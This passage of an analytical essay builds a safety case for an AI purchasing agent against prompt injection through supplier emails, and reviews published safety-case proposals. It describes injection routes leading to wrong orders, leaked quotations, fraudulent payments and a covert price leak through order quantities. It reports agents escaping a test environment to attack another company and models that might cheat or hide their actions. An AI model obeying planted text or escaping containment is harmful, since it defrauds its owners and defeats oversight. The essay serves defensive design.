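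| Fraudulent payment | The agent changes a supplier's bank details, and the company pays €30,000 to a thief | Hazardous |
| Attack on others | The agent sends malicious mail to suppliers from the company's address | Hazardous |

None of the six is catastrophic, but only because of what this company buys. If a hospital used the same agent to order medicines, a wrong order could kill a patient.

The owner also has to rate failures in combination, as aircraft makers do. Suppose planted text makes the agent place ten wrong orders a day and leave them out of its reports to the buyer. If nobody notices for 20 working days, the company loses

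20 × €5,000 = €100,000,

and a major condition has become a hazardous one. To prevent this, the ordering software can email the buyer a list of each day's orders without involving the agent. If he reads it every morning, the loss stays close to one day's limit and the class goes back to major. A classifier that catches most injections would not change the class, because it makes the loss rarer but no smaller.

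The owner then decides how much protection each class needs. For a minor condition, the model's own resistance to attack and a log are enough. A major condition needs at least one limit that ordinary software or staff enforce. A hazardous condition needs two such limits that don't share a weakness. This applies aviation's rule for catastrophic conditions one class lower.

### Stating the attacker

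Safety engineers usually argue about harm from a system's intended use and leave out adversarial use, according to Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. The agent's case therefore needs a design-basis threat. The owner chooses an outsider who

- can email the buying department from 20 addresses and publish web pages that the agent may read;
- has no account at the company, but may be a registered supplier or may have taken over a supplier's mailbox;
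- is an expert with a month to spare and a rented copy of the same model;
- knows the agent's tools, limits and standing instructions, and every published injection.

The last item is deliberately pessimistic, because company details can leak and a defence that depends on secrecy is hard to test. This attacker scores 15, or medium feasibility, on the carmakers' attack-potential scale.

The design-basis threat leaves out a dishonest employee who can change the agent's settings, an intruder in the company's network, and anyone who tampers with the model at its maker. The case has to list who deals with each of them, here the IT department and the model's maker. The design-basis threat also leaves out an attacker who has six months to work or better tools. The owner does not claim that the model would resist such an attacker, although the spending limits would still apply.

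### Rewriting the device claims

Most of the claims come from the 2013 device case by Bloomfield and colleagues. In the table, "carries over" means the kind of evidence used for a pump also works for the agent.

| Claim about the agent | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers know how to use it | Carries over | Training records, including security awareness |
| Its permissions and settings are correct | Carries over | A second person's check and a nightly comparison with the approved list |
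| It orders correctly from ordinary emails | Carries over | Results on a large sample of genuine emails |
| The software around the model enforces its limits | Carries over | Code review and tests with forbidden tool calls |
| It handles ordinary faults | Carries over | Tests with outages and damaged files |
| The agent in use matches the one that testers examined | Needs new evidence | A fixed model version and notice of any change |
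| It protects valuable information | Needs new evidence | Tests that try to send each kind of file outside |
| It doesn't help attackers harm other companies | Needs new evidence | Tests of what it can send, and to whom |
| Staff spot false requests for approval | Needs new evidence | Unannounced fake requests |
| The company notices an attack and stops it in time | Needs new evidence | Fake malicious quotations and timed drills |
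| The model never obeys a stranger's text | No known evidence | Tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried |
| The model will resist injections that nobody has invented yet | No known evidence | None |

The claim that the system in use matches the one tested changes most. A hospital could show on delivery that its 400 pumps matched the one an evaluator had examined, but the agent's owner has to show every day that the agent still matches the tested one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company behind a rented model may update it without the owner's control. If that company offers no fixed version, the claim belongs with those that no known evidence supports.

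The 2013 tree also included a claim that the system doesn't leak information useful to an attacker. The owner can drop it because the design-basis threat includes an attacker who knows the agent's instructions and limits, so the case no longer depends on keeping them secret.

### Resting the main claim on the model

The main claim is that the attacker in the design-basis threat can't use text planted in what the agent reads to cause a hazardous failure condition, leak a quotation, or waste more than €5,000 a day on wrong orders. The owner can support this with either a resistance claim or a limits claim.

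The resistance claim is that the attacker's text won't cause the model to make a harmful tool call. The evidence would come from testers with her skills, time and resources who attack this agent on its own tasks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives sensible conditions for such a test. It recommends testers who are more competent than the attackers they represent and who earn large sums for succeeding. It also recommends that the developer not train the model on the testers' attempts, apart from routine fixes, so that the defences don't work only against one team's methods.

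Suppose the attacker sends 100 emails and the owner wants her chance of succeeding at least once to stay below 1%. Each email may then succeed at most about once in 10,000 attempts. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none works, the true success rate could still be about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. The owner therefore needs

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000

failed attempts. The public contest described earlier produced about 21,000 attempts per model, and a company that buys office supplies won't pay for more than that. Even 30,000 failures would be convincing only if the attempts were as good as hers.

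### Resting the main claim on outside limits

The limits claim is that the main claim holds even if she chooses every tool call the agent makes. The owner changes the original design to support this:

| Failure condition | Limits outside the model |
|---|---|
| Wrong order | The ordering software refuses orders above €500 and orders to unregistered suppliers |
| Run of wrong orders | The ordering software stops at €5,000 a day and emails the buyer the day's list |
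| Leaked quotation | The agent can send only a standard request for a quotation, with no free text |
| Leaked personal file | The file store blocks the agent's account from personnel files, and the standard request has no room for their contents |
| Fraudulent payment | The agent can't edit supplier records, and accounts staff phone the supplier before they change bank details |
| Attack on others | The agent can send only the standard request, and the mail server removes links and attachments from it |

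The screen that shows the agent's answers also has to block outside images and links, because of EchoLeak.

Testers check this claim by sending forbidden tool calls directly to the ordering software. Every call should fail each time the test is run, because that software never reads the supplier's email.

The tests should also look for harm that the limits permit. For example, a supplier whose planted text controls the agent could use the quantity field in the standard request to learn a rival's price. If the rival's price is €417, she could have the agent request 417 chairs from her. The owner can prevent this leak by having the software copy the quantity from the buyer's original instruction.

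The owner still has to accept some losses. The attacker can waste up to €5,000 a day on real goods from registered suppliers. She can also make the agent mislead the buyer, for example by telling him that a supplier has a new bank account. The phone call guards against this only if staff use a number they already had. The limits are also inconvenient, since the buyer has to write all other emails himself and a new supplier's first order has to wait until somebody registers the supplier.

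Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish "intrinsic" claims, which depend on the model's own behaviour, from "control-based" claims, which depend on restrictions around it. They count filters as controls, which doesn't suit prompt injection because a filter that is itself a language model may also follow instructions in the attacker's email. It is safer to put a safeguard under the limits claim only if the attacker's text can't change what the safeguard does.

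The finished case relies on the limits claim for major and hazardous conditions. It uses test results on the model's resistance to attack only to estimate how often the buyer will have to return unwanted printer paper.

### What breaks each claim

If the model changes, the evidence for the resistance claim no longer applies, even if the new model is better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. Those failures didn't involve a supplier's email, but they show that old tests may miss a new model's failures.

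The limits claim mostly holds, and the owner can repeat the forbidden calls in an afternoon to check it. But it assumes that the model can't break the software that enforces the limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. The assumption is reasonable for an agent with four narrow tools, but it would be much weaker if the company let the agent write and run its own programs.

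**The tools change.** Suppose the company lets the agent register new suppliers to save the buyer time. The attacker's email can now get her registered, and the agent can then send her orders and requests for quotations. The ordering software hasn't changed, but the limit to registered suppliers no longer protects the company from her. The resistance tests are also out of date, because the testers ran them on the model without this tool.

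**The attackers' knowledge changes.** If somebody publishes an injection that works on the agent's model, the attack's score can fall from 15 to 1 overnight and the resistance claim fails. The limits claim doesn't depend on the wording of an email, and the attacker already knows the limits. That claim fails if she learns of an ordinary bug, such as one where cancelling an order restores the day's allowance even though the goods have already left the warehouse. The owner can fix such a bug completely, but nobody has managed to do that with prompt injection.

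### When to reopen the case

The owner writes down in advance which events reopen the case and what happens until somebody has reviewed it:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| The model's maker changes the model | The agent drafts orders and a person places them until testers have finished |
| Somebody wants to add a tool, a permission or a source of text | The change waits until the owner has redone the failure conditions and the forbidden-call tests |
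| Somebody wants to raise a limit | The owner classes the affected conditions again first |
| Researchers publish an injection that beats one of the most robust models | Testers try it on the agent within two working days |
| The limits block a call that the buyer didn't ask for, or the agent obeys a fake quotation | The owner treats it as a successful injection and looks for the text that caused it |
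| Three months pass | Testers repeat the attacks, and the owner reviews the design-basis threat |

A blocked call is easy to neglect because it does no harm. The blogger thezvi makes the same point about OpenAI's safety guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, and wants companies to count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. For the purchasing agent, a blocked call may mean that an attacker has already got past the model and needs only one mistake in the limits to cause damage.

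The severity classes also determine how quickly the company has to react. At €5,000 a day, losses reach the €10,000 boundary of the hazardous class after two days, so a review that takes a month would be too slow. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI wants training runs to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Similarly, the owner can have the ordering software suspend the agent's account if nobody has dealt with a blocked call by the end of the day.

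Few published safety cases link their claims to monitoring in use and to decisions about the system. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% did so.

### What published proposals assume about attackers

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that developers of the most capable models should write safety cases, as aviation and nuclear companies do. The debate is still "nascent", according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The main proposals address different adversaries, and none was written to address the attacker who emails a quotation.

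Clymer and colleagues consider a hypothetical assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. The attacker is a user of the assistant, a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Testers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and a model converts that time into an estimate of risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year try. With an unrestricted assistant the work takes 40 days, half of them persist that long, and 2% of those succeed. That gives

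10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 successes a year.

If the safeguards add 60 days and only one person in ten persists for 100 days, the figure falls to

10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02.

The developer multiplies this by the damage from a success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. The full model uses curves instead of a single cut-off.

The developer keeps testing after release and corrects any dangerous trend within a month. In one simulation, a method that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the acceptable level, so correcting it within a month was fast enough. But the result depends on example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

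Much of this doesn't fit planted text. Identity checks and account bans work on users, but this attacker has no account. She also doesn't need weeks of help from the model, since one email can cause an order within minutes. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-acting threats as an open question. Their case also includes the claim that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one named route. For an agent with tools, that claim would be false unless something else stopped planted text.

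*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a similar adversary. It bases a misuse case either on the model's inability to help or on measures that stop people from misusing it.

Lee and colleagues provide general templates for claims, arguments and evidence. They mention prompt injection as a behaviour that people discover late, and they list adversarial testing as a type of evidence. But the templates don't require anyone to specify an attacker, so someone could fill in every field without deciding whom the system has to withstand.

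In the case study, a government pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score tenders, so the AI reads text written by suppliers. The safety case's main claim is that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human paired with the AI 2.8% of the time. The difference is less than half a tender, so it doesn't show an improvement, though it may support the claim that the new arrangement is no worse for ordinary tenders.

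It doesn't show what happens when a supplier hides a request for full marks in a tender. The remaining human reviewer is a useful safeguard, because a planted instruction might produce an AI score far above the human one. The pilot's owner could check the tender for hidden text whenever there is a large gap between the scores, instead of treating the gap as a difference of opinion.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The danger it addresses is the model itself, which might cheat, hide what it did or escape.

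*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI's guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model, so they don't apply to a supplier's email to a customer's agent. They do recommend attacking every service the model could reach during training, such as a cache of web pages. Strangers may have written those pages, but the attacks are meant to find gaps through which the model could escape.

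OpenAI's November text also covers deployment, where it relies more on the model's alignment and system-level controls. It says OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most settings. Monitoring actions could also help against planted text, since a wrong order looks the same whether the model's own goals or a stranger's email caused it.

### Do such cases give false confidence?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans that would require an AI company to convince outside auditors before it releases a model. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and he thinks companies would probably carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He also raises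 a more minor problem, that auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety because a standard for a good case is hard to write down. He isn't against assessing risk, but he wants restrictions on AI development now, before the science of risk assessment is mature.

Clymer and colleagues had already answered part of this in 2025. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, as long as people are cautious about results that depend heavily on its details. They also warn that very conservative assumptions can raise so many false alarms that they burden companies needlessly. thezvi doesn't think OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but still wants the company to follow them.

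OpenAI had defended its approach on 18 November, twelve days before Westover's article. It wrote that its new requirements, which include safety cases, slow releases but give it more confidence, and it mentioned holding back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. That is evidence that a company can stop a release, but weak evidence about safety cases, because OpenAI announced the decision at about the same time as its first guidelines for them.

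Westover's argument about frontier models applies only partly to the purchasing agent. It applies fully to the resistance claim, because nobody can yet show that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions. The limits claim doesn't depend on the model's behavior, since it concerns what the ordering software accepts. But relying on narrow limits works only because the agent needs so little power to do its job. An agent that has to write software or run a company's network can't be useful within such limits, and its owner would have to depend much more on the model.

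A small company also faces pressure to approve the agent. The buying department wants it, and if that department also writes the case, it will be tempted to class a leaked quotation as minor. OpenAI proposes that several senior managers each be able to veto a training run. The smaller company could give a veto to someone in accounts, who would have to deal with a fraudulent payment. The summary for managers should include the two claims that no known evidence supports and the possible loss of €5,000 a day.

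The list of failure conditions can also mislead, because a reader may assume it is complete. thezvi has the same worry about cases that work by listing risks. The owner can reduce the problem by starting from the agent's tools, which the software can list exactly, and asking what the worst use of each would be. That would catch the price hidden in the number of chairs. It could still miss harm that reaches the company through a person, such as an answer that persuades the buyer to install a program from a supplier's website.
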